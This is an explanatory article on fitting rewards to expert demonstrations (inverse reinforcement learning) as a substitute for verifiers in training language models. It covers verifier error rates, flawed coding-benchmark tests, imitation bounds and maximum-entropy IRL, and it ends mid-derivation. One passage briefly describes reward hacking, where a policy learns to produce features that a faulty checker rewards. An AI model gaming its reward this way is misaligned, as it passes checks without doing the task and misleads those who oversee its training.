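# What a reward learned from demonstrations can and cannot do in place of a verifier

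## Demonstrations, rewards and verifiers

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, from examples of what an expert did. It looks for a rule under which the expert's behaviour scores best, or close to best. For language models, it naturally suits tasks that have many expert examples but no program that can check an answer, such as writing a legal opinion or a proof in ordinary prose. A developer can fit a reward function to the examples and then train a model to score well on it, much as developers of mathematics and coding models train against an automatic check, called a *verifier*. How far a fitted reward can replace a verifier depends on what a verifier provides.

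### From imitation to reward

A school question can illustrate demonstrations, rewards and verifiers. If a pump delivers 5 litres a minute, how long does it take to fill a 900-litre tank? The answer is 3 hours.

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it gives a probability to every possible next token, and the product of the probabilities of the tokens in an answer is the probability of the whole answer. The model is thus a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of output $y$ given prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. A *demonstration* is an output written by an expert, who may be a person or a stronger model. An example is a worked solution that divides 900 by 5 to get 180 minutes and converts them to 3 hours.

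The simplest use of demonstrations is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which adjusts the weights so that the policy gives the demonstrated outputs high probability. Over a set $D$ of prompts and expert outputs, training maximises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, with one term for each token of the expert's solution. Training computes each term given the expert's preceding text, so the model never attempts the question itself. The sum also doesn't depend on whether 3 hours is right, and a demonstration that ended in "2 hours" would affect the weights just as strongly.

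Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. A *reward function* assigns a number to each output, or to each step of it, and training makes outputs with higher numbers more likely. According to *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste using a learned judge, and reinforcement learning with a program as judge teaches judgement.

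How a number becomes a change in the weights is easiest to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this job. As Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, set it out, the policy writes $G$ answers to the same question, each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares each reward with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s+\epsilon}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the pump question, and two earn a reward of 1 while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful answer gets $A = +1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.58$. Training makes the two successes more probable and the six failures less so. If all eight answers fail or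 all eight succeed, every $A$ is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

Left to itself, this process can carry a model a long way from where it began and damage skills that the reward does not measure. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The usual charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

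$$\text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

the average, over the policy's own outputs, of how much more probable each has become on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two policies agree on every output. An answer that the policy now writes four times as often as the reference did contributes $\log 4$, or about 1.39, each time it comes up.

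### Training against a program

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, an openly published recipe for training language models, gave *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) its name. They took the objective already in use for training on human preferences and put a checking program where the learned reward model had been. For a prompt $x$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the check passes,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

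The constant $\alpha$ is the reward for a correct answer, which Lambert and colleagues set at 10 after pilot runs, and $\beta$ scales the penalty for departing from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.05$, one of the values they tried, the penalty for an answer that has become four times as probable as under the reference policy is about 0.07, compared with a possible reward of 10.

They applied this to roughly 30,000 prompts: school word problems from GSM8K, competition problems from MATH, and instructions with constraints that a program can test. The gains were modest and came on the kinds of tasks the program checked. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. When they lowered $\beta$ and let the policy drift further, its average score across all evaluations typically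 fell. They also tried adding a learned reward model's score to the result of the program's check, but using the check alone worked better. But that reward model was trained on general preference data, so the result is weak evidence about a reward fitted to expert solutions of the same task.

For the GSM8K questions, the program compares the final number in the output with the number in the answer key. The key for the pump question is 3, so "the tank is full after 3 hours" passes. "After 3 minutes" also passes and "after 180 minutes" fails, because the program doesn't check units.

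MATH answers can be fractions, intervals or algebraic expressions, and need more machinery. The procedure in *Entropy Regularization* (2026) runs as follows:

1. Extract the last answer that the model placed in a box, or failing that an explicit statement of the final answer. The program never falls back on the last numeral in the text, because a digit in the working may happen to match the key.
2. Normalise the extracted answer and the key under two sets of conventions for fractions, roots, units and the like, and accept a match under either.
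3. If both are real numbers, compare them with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$.
4. Otherwise subtract one expression from the other symbolically and accept if the difference simplifies to zero, with a limit of five seconds.

Since the second step strips units, this longer procedure would probably not rescue "180 minutes" either.

### Three sources of a score

A program of this kind is a *verifier*, a procedure that checks an output against the task. A *ground-truth signal* is an observation of whether the output did the task. For example, a competent reader might go through the pump solution, or someone might fill the tank and time it. A *learned reward* is a reward function fitted to data, in this case demonstrations. It is usually a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a number.

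| | Ground-truth signal | Verifier | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| On which inputs can one evaluate it? | Those where someone can observe whether the output did the task | Those that come with an answer key, tests or another formal criterion, in a format the program can read | Any input the network accepts, including questions unlike every demonstration |
| What fixes its value? | Whether the output did the task | The program's rules, together with the key or the tests | The demonstrations, the design of the network and the fitting procedure |
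| Does a query bring new information about the task? | Yes | Yes, as far as the key and the rules are right | No: the number follows from weights that the fitting has already set |
| What does a query cost? | Often expert time or a trial in the world | Usually machine time: seconds or less for a mathematics answer, more for a large test suite | One run of a network |

A learned reward differs most from a verifier on the third question. When a program checks the policy's answer to a new problem against the key, it uses a record that someone made for that problem, and the policy may not have known what the record contained. A learned reward has no such record. It might give 0.83 to "3 hours" and 0.79 to "2 hours", but both scores would be extrapolations from expert solutions to other problems. They could be good extrapolations, and a network that has learned a lot of arithmetic may well rank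 the right answer first. But running the network on the same answer a thousand times adds no information beyond what the demonstrations and its earlier training already contained.

The learned reward and the verifier are closer in cost. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) collected 307,420 verdicts from four mathematics checkers on ordinary processors, with a limit of five seconds per answer. A learned reward has to run a network for each score, which costs more than comparing two strings but usually far less than an hour of an expert's time.

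### The errors of verifiers

The pump example has already produced both kinds of mistake a verifier can make. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of such mistakes, write $r^*$ for the reward the designer intends (1 for a correct response, 0 for an incorrect one) and $\tilde r$ for the reward the program actually emits. A *false positive* rewards an incorrect response, at rate $\rho^+$; a *false negative* rejects a correct one, at rate $\rho^-$. If the errors depend on nothing except whether the response is correct, then

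$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*.$$

With a perfect check, the reward for a right answer is 1 higher than the reward for a wrong one. Errors shrink this gap, on average, to $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, a rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives on 500 competition problems, which gives $J \approx 0.90$. A language model verifying the same set had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, so its $J$ is about 0.50. Errors that are random in this sense mostly slow learning down. The formula does not cover errors tied to some feature of the response. A policy can learn to produce that feature to earn reward, which is called *reward hacking*.

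Even defining $r^*$ requires the designer to decide whether the reasoning must be valid or only the final answer matters. Suppose a solver works out 900 divided by 5 as 300, then counts 100 minutes to the hour and writes "3 hours". The two mistakes cancel, so the answer is right. A check of the final answer passes this solution, which is correct if only the answer matters but a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning.

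The size of the errors depends on the program and on what it has to read. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on model answers to four sets of mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers passed were correct, but on average the checkers recognised only 86% of the correct answers. They missed some because of differences in units, and the paper uses the same example as the pump problem, "3 hours" against "180 minutes". Huang, Zeng and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge which answers were correct, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000.

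Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was provably an error and no judge was needed. The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. A full stop at the end of an expression could cause a rejection. One checker also accepted 10,001 when the reference answer was 10,000, because its tolerance is a fixed proportion of the answer. Xin did not measure how often real models write such variants, so these percentages cannot predict the loss in a training run.

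For code, the verifier is a set of tests. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the original fix, then writes its own fix without seeing the tests. It succeeds only if its code passes all the tests that the original fix made pass and all those that check that the rest of the software still works. Before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, three experts reviewed each problem to weed out unfair tests.

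OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, each examined by at least six engineers, that found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the description leaves open. For example, one problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests required behaviour that the description omits. In one such case, the original code change fixed three faults and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one. The remaining 5.1% had various other defects. OpenAI's summary attributes the whole 59.4% to flawed tests that reject correct work, while the detailed account attributes it to flaws in the tests, the problem description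 or both.

OpenAI picked the 138 from problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. Tests that reject correct work would be more common among such problems, so the flawed share of the 138 does not apply to the full benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 82 of the 500 would be flawed. That minimum of about 16% is still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated for the benchmark.

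Tests also let poor work through. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) that pass the benchmark's tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. That half is not a count of broken repairs, because maintainers judge more than whether the fault is fixed, and METR notes that the models, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise after feedback. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack that gives a cleaner measure of false positives. It found a known-incorrect change that passes the tests on 28.5% of the sampled problems.

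A newer benchmark did not solve the problem. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, some because their tests accept incomplete repairs.

In all these cases, someone could find the error by comparing the output with the key, the tests or the code. A learned reward will also make errors, on questions where there may be nothing to compare the output with. A developer who has demonstrations but no verifier therefore needs to know which properties of a verifier a learned reward keeps and which it loses.

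## Deciding whether a learned reward can add anything to imitation

A developer who has demonstrations can train on them directly with SFT. Fitting a reward to the same demonstrations and then training a policy against it takes more compute, and there is a simple argument that it can't help.

### The information argument

Let $D$ be the set of demonstrations, $\hat r$ the reward fitted to it, and $Z$ whatever the developer doesn't know about the task, such as which answers to new questions are correct. Mutual information, written $I$, is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $\hat r$ depends on the task only through $D$, the *data processing inequality* gives

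$$I(Z;\hat r)\le I(Z;D).$$

Processing data can lose information about $Z$ but cannot add any. This limit applies to every score that $\hat r$ produces, however often a developer queries it. Yet training against a learned reward often works better in practice than fitting the policy directly, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from this puzzle.

A verifier avoids the limit because its result depends on an answer key or a set of tests outside $D$. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) shows that $k$ pass-or-fail checks on one prompt provide at most $k$ bits. For the pump question, where two of eight answers passed, each result carries about 0.81 bits, so all eight provide at most 6.5 bits. A worked solution contains far more information but doesn't mark which features matter, so SFT fits the expert's phrasing and layout along with the division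 by 5. A check's result varies only with the features that affect passing.

For language models, the inequality must also include the pretrained weights $W$ from which the reward network starts, so the limit becomes $I(Z;\hat r)\le I(Z;D,W)$. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the scorer's own ability matters when language models compare answers with expert-written references. Policies trained on the scores of a 72-billion-parameter model reached 62.7% on mathematics, against 58.8% with a 7-billion-parameter scorer.

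SFT also starts from pretrained weights, so the knowledge in $W$ gives the learned reward an advantage only if the scorer is a stronger model than the policy, or if a model can recognise good answers that it doesn't reliably write. The second case is possible because scoring is extra computation, which can bring out conclusions that the weights imply but rarely produce. In a small example of this, Swamy and colleagues sampled many summaries from a trained policy and picked among them using a score computed from the policy's own probabilities. The picks were better than the policy's ordinary output, but those of a separately trained reward model were better still.

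### Training on the model's own outputs

*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) calls SFT *off-policy* and calls reinforcement learning *on-policy* because it samples from the model's current policy. The difference matters when one mistake leads to others, since after a wrong step the model has to continue from text unlike anything in the demonstrations.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bounds. Let a task have $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. If the policy departs from the expert with average probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that *the expert* meets, then

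$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_{\text{expert}})+T^2\epsilon.$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally explains why the loss can grow with the square of the task length. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and a policy that never recovers then loses all $T-t+1$ remaining steps. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the average loss is about 4.9 steps in a 100-step task and about 368 in a 1,000-step task.

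The second bound uses $\epsilon$ measured in the situations that *the policy itself* reaches. If one wrong step adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the excess cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. This is linear in $T$ as long as $u$ does not grow with $T$, which requires mistakes to be recoverable. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, makes this $\epsilon$ small by running the policy, asking the expert what to do at each point it reaches, and adding the answers to the training data. A developer who has only a fixed set of demonstrations can't use DAgger, because it needs an expert to label the new situations.

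A learned reward can partly fill that gap. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) analyses a game in which the policy produces its own outputs and an adversary picks the scoring function that best separates them from the expert's. If the policy comes within $\epsilon$ per step of the expert on every function the adversary may pick, and the true reward is one of those functions, the total shortfall grows no faster than $\epsilon T$. The corresponding bound for methods that train only on the expert's data grows as $\epsilon T^2$. The game requires no queries to the expert, only outputs from the policy, which for text take only computing time to generate.

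The two guarantees measure $\epsilon$ differently, which makes the gap between them look larger than it is. Suppose a wrong first step ruins all 100 steps of a task, and a policy makes this mistake 1% of the time and makes no other mistakes. It loses one step on average. Along the expert's path, the other 99 steps have no errors, so the average error rate is $\epsilon=0.01\%$ and $T^2\epsilon=1$. On the policy's own outputs, the mistake ruins every step, so the average shortfall is $\epsilon=1\%$ per step and $T\epsilon=1$. Scoring the policy's own outputs helps because the score includes the damage that follows a mistake, so training penalizes more damaging mistakes more heavily.

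The quadratic bound also makes SFT look worse than it need be. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is the one SFT uses. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the class of policies $\Pi$ contains the expert, and the policy uses the same weights at every step, as a language model does. With $n$ demonstrations the shortfall is then at most of order

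$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward. If each answer earns a single score between 0 and 1, length drops out of the formula. If each step earns up to 1, $R=T$ and the dependence is linear. Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the expert cannot improve on this without further assumptions.

The quadratic dependence on task length can return when the expert's behavior varies, as human writers' wording does, if rewards add up over steps and mistakes are hard to recover from. A model may also be unable to represent what the expert does. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task, and simplified tests on text gave a similar though less clear result. Compounding errors are therefore a good reason to try a learned reward on long tasks where an early mistake ruins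 the result, but a weak reason to try one on short answers.

### When judging is simpler than producing

To check a route through a maze, you only need to confirm that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to give the right direction at every junction. If the rule for judging is simpler than the rule for acting, a learner might need fewer examples to learn to judge than to learn to act.

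Swamy and colleagues' 2025 paper makes this idea precise, starting with cases where learning a reward before training the policy gains nothing. Their main setting is preference data, in which each example is a pair of outputs and a label for the better one. They prove that if the reward class and the policy class match one to one, and each stage of training finds its exact optimum, then fitting a reward and training a policy against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly.

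For demonstrations they examine SPIN, a method that treats the expert's output as the better of a pair and the model's own sample as the worse. In its linear form, SPIN adds a term to the SFT gradient that averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all outputs sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so sampling from the model adds computation and noise but leaves the expected update unchanged. Sampling alone is therefore not enough to beat SFT.

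The proposed explanation for the practical advantage is that training finds simple reward functions from fewer examples, even in a large network. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. A theorem supports part of this explanation. If the policy class can exactly represent the optimal policy for the fitted reward, the two-stage method returns the most likely policy within that smaller set. The theorem doesn't show that training real networks tends to produce simple rewards, which remains a hypothesis.

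They tested it on summarising Reddit posts. One set of policies was trained directly on the preference pairs. The other was trained on the best and worst of 25 new summaries per post, as ranked by a reward model fitted to the same pairs. Both sets used the same starting model and training algorithm, and GPT-4o judged the results. The policies trained using the reward model won by 10 to 12 percentage points, a margin that stayed roughly constant as the amount of preference data varied.

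Nearly tripling the number of posts used for fresh samples barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples merely make optimisation easier. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as reward models of the same size as the policy, as we would expect if judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

The hypothesis also predicts where the advantage should disappear:

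- **Very short outputs.** With two-word summaries there is little to plan, so producing is about as simple as judging. The gain shrank to about 1 point at best.
- **A complicated reward.** Swamy and colleagues replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. A judge must then in effect know the human summary, and a model that knows it can simply write it out. The gain was zero.
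- **Unlimited data.** With enough examples, direct training would pin down the right policy everywhere. This is only a prediction, since the gap stayed open at every dataset size they tried.

All of this evidence comes from preference pairs, each of which includes a worse output. Demonstrations include no bad examples, so the results may not fully carry over. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies learning from demonstrations in theory. It assumes that the rule for which answers are correct comes from a small class, but makes no such assumption about how the expert chooses among a question's correct answers. In this setting, natural methods based on likelihood, the family that includes SFT, can fail, and other methods are needed. The paper leaves open how this applies when both the reward and the policy are large neural networks.

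The most direct experimental support for a learned reward adding something to imitation is *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), whose method, RARO, learns from demonstrations alone and outperformed other verifier-free methods in the paper's tests. But plain SFT may be too weak a baseline. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) shifts expert solutions towards text the base model would be likely to write, then applies ordinary SFT. The resulting models could generalise better and forget less than those trained by plain SFT or by on-policy methods, including reinforcement learning. Some of the benefit of on-policy training may therefore be available without any reward. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that the SFT loss is the same for human answers, search results and samples filtered by a reward, so a comparison with reinforcement learning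 has to state where the demonstrations came from.

### Surpassing the expert

A policy that only matches the expert already satisfies the fitting objective of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call this a critical flaw, because a reward fitted to mediocre demonstrations leads to a mediocre policy. Some versions of IRL tolerate occasional mistakes by the expert, but they still tie the policy's performance to the expert's.

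Their method, T-REX, adds a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. A network gives each moment $s$ of a demonstration $\tau$ a reward $\hat r(s)$, and the modelled probability that $\tau_j$ is better than $\tau_i$ is

$$\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}.$$

Training raises this probability for pairs in which $\tau_j$ is ranked higher, mostly on short clips, so that a few demonstrations yield thousands of comparisons. The reward has to increase with whatever makes some demonstrations better than others, and it can keep increasing beyond the best of them. A single ranked pair also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would make any set of demonstrations look optimal.

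Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents, ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. These figures are from the best of three training runs, so they overstate the method's typical performance. The learned reward for Pong was higher for long games with close scores, though the policy still did slightly better than its best demonstration.

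A complete ranking of 12 games carries at most 29 bits, but it gives information about quality that the games alone did not contain. The ranking can be imperfect. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX tolerated about 15% wrongly ordered pairs. With rankings from online workers, who ordered 63% to 88% of pairs correctly depending on the game, it still beat the demonstrator on five of the eight games. Ranking demonstrations by when a learning agent produced them, with later ones assumed better, also gave useful rewards on the simulated robot tasks. A law firm that keeps successive drafts of its opinions may already have such a ranking, although Brown and colleagues tested only games and simulated robots.

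### Other stand-ins for a verifier

A reward fitted to demonstrations has several competitors, and they differ most in the data they require.

| Source of the score | Data for fitting it | Needed for each training prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reward fitted to demonstrations | Expert outputs | Only the prompt |
| Preference reward model | Pairs of outputs, with the better one marked | Only the prompt |
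| Judge with a rubric | None, if an existing model can judge well enough | Written criteria, either general or specific to the prompt |
| Model-based matching | None, or verdicts from a larger model | A reference answer |
| Probability of the reference answer | None | A reference answer |

Preference data compares good outputs with worse ones, which demonstrations don't do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists the drawbacks of preference data as noisy and ambiguous labels, high labelling costs and the privacy risk of showing data to annotators. With a rubric, experts write criteria instead of examples. This suits tasks where experts can say what they look for, but the score is only as good as the judging model's application of the criteria.

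Su and colleagues studied matching and found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data, and 45.4% of those across many subjects, had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could check. When given an expert's reference answer, two different language models agreed closely on which responses were correct (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was above 0.86). This suggests that comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than judging it alone, although the models may share mistakes. The SFT baseline reached 45.7% on mathematics, well below the policies trained on model-based scores, but it was trained on reference answers without worked reasoning, so it is weak evidence about SFT on full solutions.

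Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, do without a judge. The policy writes reasoning $c$, and the reward is the log-probability that the same policy then gives to the reference answer $a^*$. Averaging this reward over samples gives a lower bound on what they would like to maximise:

$$\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x)=\log\mathbb{E}_c\big[\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,c)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_c\big[\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,c)\big].$$

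Suppose one line of reasoning about the pump gives "3 hours" a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.05. The average of the logarithms is $-1.61$, while the logarithm of the average is $-0.86$. Averaging the probabilities of several samples before taking the logarithm narrows this gap.

Tang and colleagues' method did as well as training with a verifier on mathematics with checkable answers. It also outperformed SFT on long proofs, but the comparison used the probability that the trained model assigned to the reference proofs, which is close to what the method optimises. This result does not show that the model's own proofs were more often valid.

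Both methods that use a reference answer rely on a record for the specific problem, as a verifier does. A developer with demonstrations already has such records, since each expert output can serve as the reference for its prompt. The case for a learned reward is therefore strongest when many training prompts have no expert output, or when good outputs vary so much, as poems do, that comparison with one example is uninformative.

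### What the learned reward costs

Demonstrations may need no extra work if they are a by-product of ordinary work, but any that the developer commissions take expert time. Policy training can take more compute than a single run, because many IRL methods update the reward as the policy changes, or train a new policy for each candidate reward. *Escaping the Verifier* lists sample efficiency among the problems for future work.

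Scoring the answers adds to this. With 30,000 prompts, as in Tülu 3, and eight answers per prompt, one pass requires 240,000 runs of the reward network.

Labels for testing are the easiest requirement to overlook. A developer who wants to know how often the reward gives bad work a passing score needs experts to judge outputs from the trained policy. Measuring an error rate near 10% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 judgements, or more than 190 hours of expert time at half an hour each. Those judgements are ground-truth signals, and for some projects they would be more useful as training data for a preference model than as a test of a reward fitted without them.

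### A decision procedure

1. Check whether the prompts come with tests or an answer key. If they do, use a verifier. If the expert outputs contain answers that a model can compare with new ones, try matching or the probability of the reference answer.
2. Reserve some prompts and enough expert hours to judge outputs on them. Without these, stop at SFT, since nobody could tell whether anything more elaborate had helped.
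3. Train the strongest imitation baseline available, including SFT on demonstrations shifted towards the model's own style, and have experts judge it. If it is good enough, stop.
4. If the aim is to do better than the expert, collect rankings of the demonstrations, or other evidence of quality, before fitting a reward.
5. Fit a reward once and have the baseline write, say, 16 answers to each reserved prompt. Ask experts to compare the highest-scoring answer with one chosen at random, without telling them which is which. If they show no clear preference for the highest-scoring answers, don't train against that reward. If they do, weigh the size of the improvement against the cost of a full training run.

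## Fitting a reward to demonstrations, step by step

Demonstrations alone don't determine which reward to fit, because many rewards are consistent with them, including a reward of zero everywhere. Much of the research on IRL has looked for ways to exclude such a reward or to make the choice among the consistent rewards matter less.

### From optimal actions to probabilities

IRL was developed in robotics and planning, where papers describe a task as a series of *states* (situations) and *actions* (choices). For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action is the next token.

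In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. They then needed a rule for choosing among them. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), they looked for the reward with the largest gap between the expert's actions and the alternatives, limited the reward's size and favoured rewards that are zero in most states. This rule excludes the all-zero reward only by convention, since the demonstrations give no evidence that the expert's real goal is the one with the largest gap.

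Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to match the expert without identifying the expert's reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s)=w\cdot F(s)$. For driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. The expected total reward of a policy is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ lists how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, then

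$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\le\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|,$$

where $\mu_E$ is the expert's list. A policy whose feature averages are within $\epsilon$ of the expert's therefore performs within $\epsilon$ of the expert, whatever the true weights are. Their algorithm works towards such a policy as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
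3. If the margin is at most $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise train a policy that is optimal for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

A suitable random mixture of the policies on the list then performs within $\epsilon$ of the expert. Abbeel and Ng point out that the weights from the last round may not resemble the expert's. The guarantee weakens if the features leave out something the expert cares about.

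Matching averages still leaves a choice between policies. Suppose 80% of expert solutions to the pump question convert the result to hours and 90% show the division. A policy can match both figures by doing both things in 80% of its solutions, or in as few as 70%. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, among all those that match. This adds no preference that the averages don't require. The result has an exponential form,

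$$P(y)=\frac{e^{w\cdot F(y)}}{Z},$$

where $F(y)$ now counts the features of a whole output and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If we treat each of the four combinations of the two habits as one output, the weights come out at $\log 4\approx1.39$ for converting and $\log 9\approx2.20$ for showing the division. Then 72% of solutions do both, as they would if the habits were independent.

The exponential form also allows for an expert's occasional mistakes, because outputs with lower rewards are less probable but not impossible. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a model of this form to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The best earlier IRL method they tested reached 77.7%, and a rule that picks the fastest road reached 72.4%.

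Later work extended the idea to environments where the same action can have different results. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the extended version, maximum causal entropy IRL, as the most popular formulation. Text generation doesn't need this extension, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text.

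### Adding the reference policy

Under the 2008 formula, outputs with equal rewards are equally probable. This is a poor default for text because nearly every possible string of tokens is gibberish. Methods for language models instead start from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and use rewards to shift its probabilities. The derivation below follows *Escaping the Verifier*.

Let $r_\phi(x,y)$ be a reward network with weights $\phi$. For one prompt $x$, the policy should maximise

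$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the objective that Lambert and colleagues used with a verifier, except that the network's score replaces the result of the check. To solve it, define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}.$$

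Taking logarithms gives $r_\phi=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into $J$ cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy for this reward. A reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of one answer against another by $e\approx2.72$ at $\beta=1$ and by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, at $\beta=0.05$. Real training stops far short of that optimum.

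This formula turns fitting the reward into a standard statistical problem. Every choice of $\phi$ implies a policy, and the policy gives the demonstrations some probability. Fitting looks for the $\phi$ that makes this probability as large as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\tfrac1\beta r_\phi(x,y)-\log Z(x)\Big].$$

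The reference term doesn't depend on $\phi$. The gradient of $\log Z$ is an average over the outputs of the implied policy:

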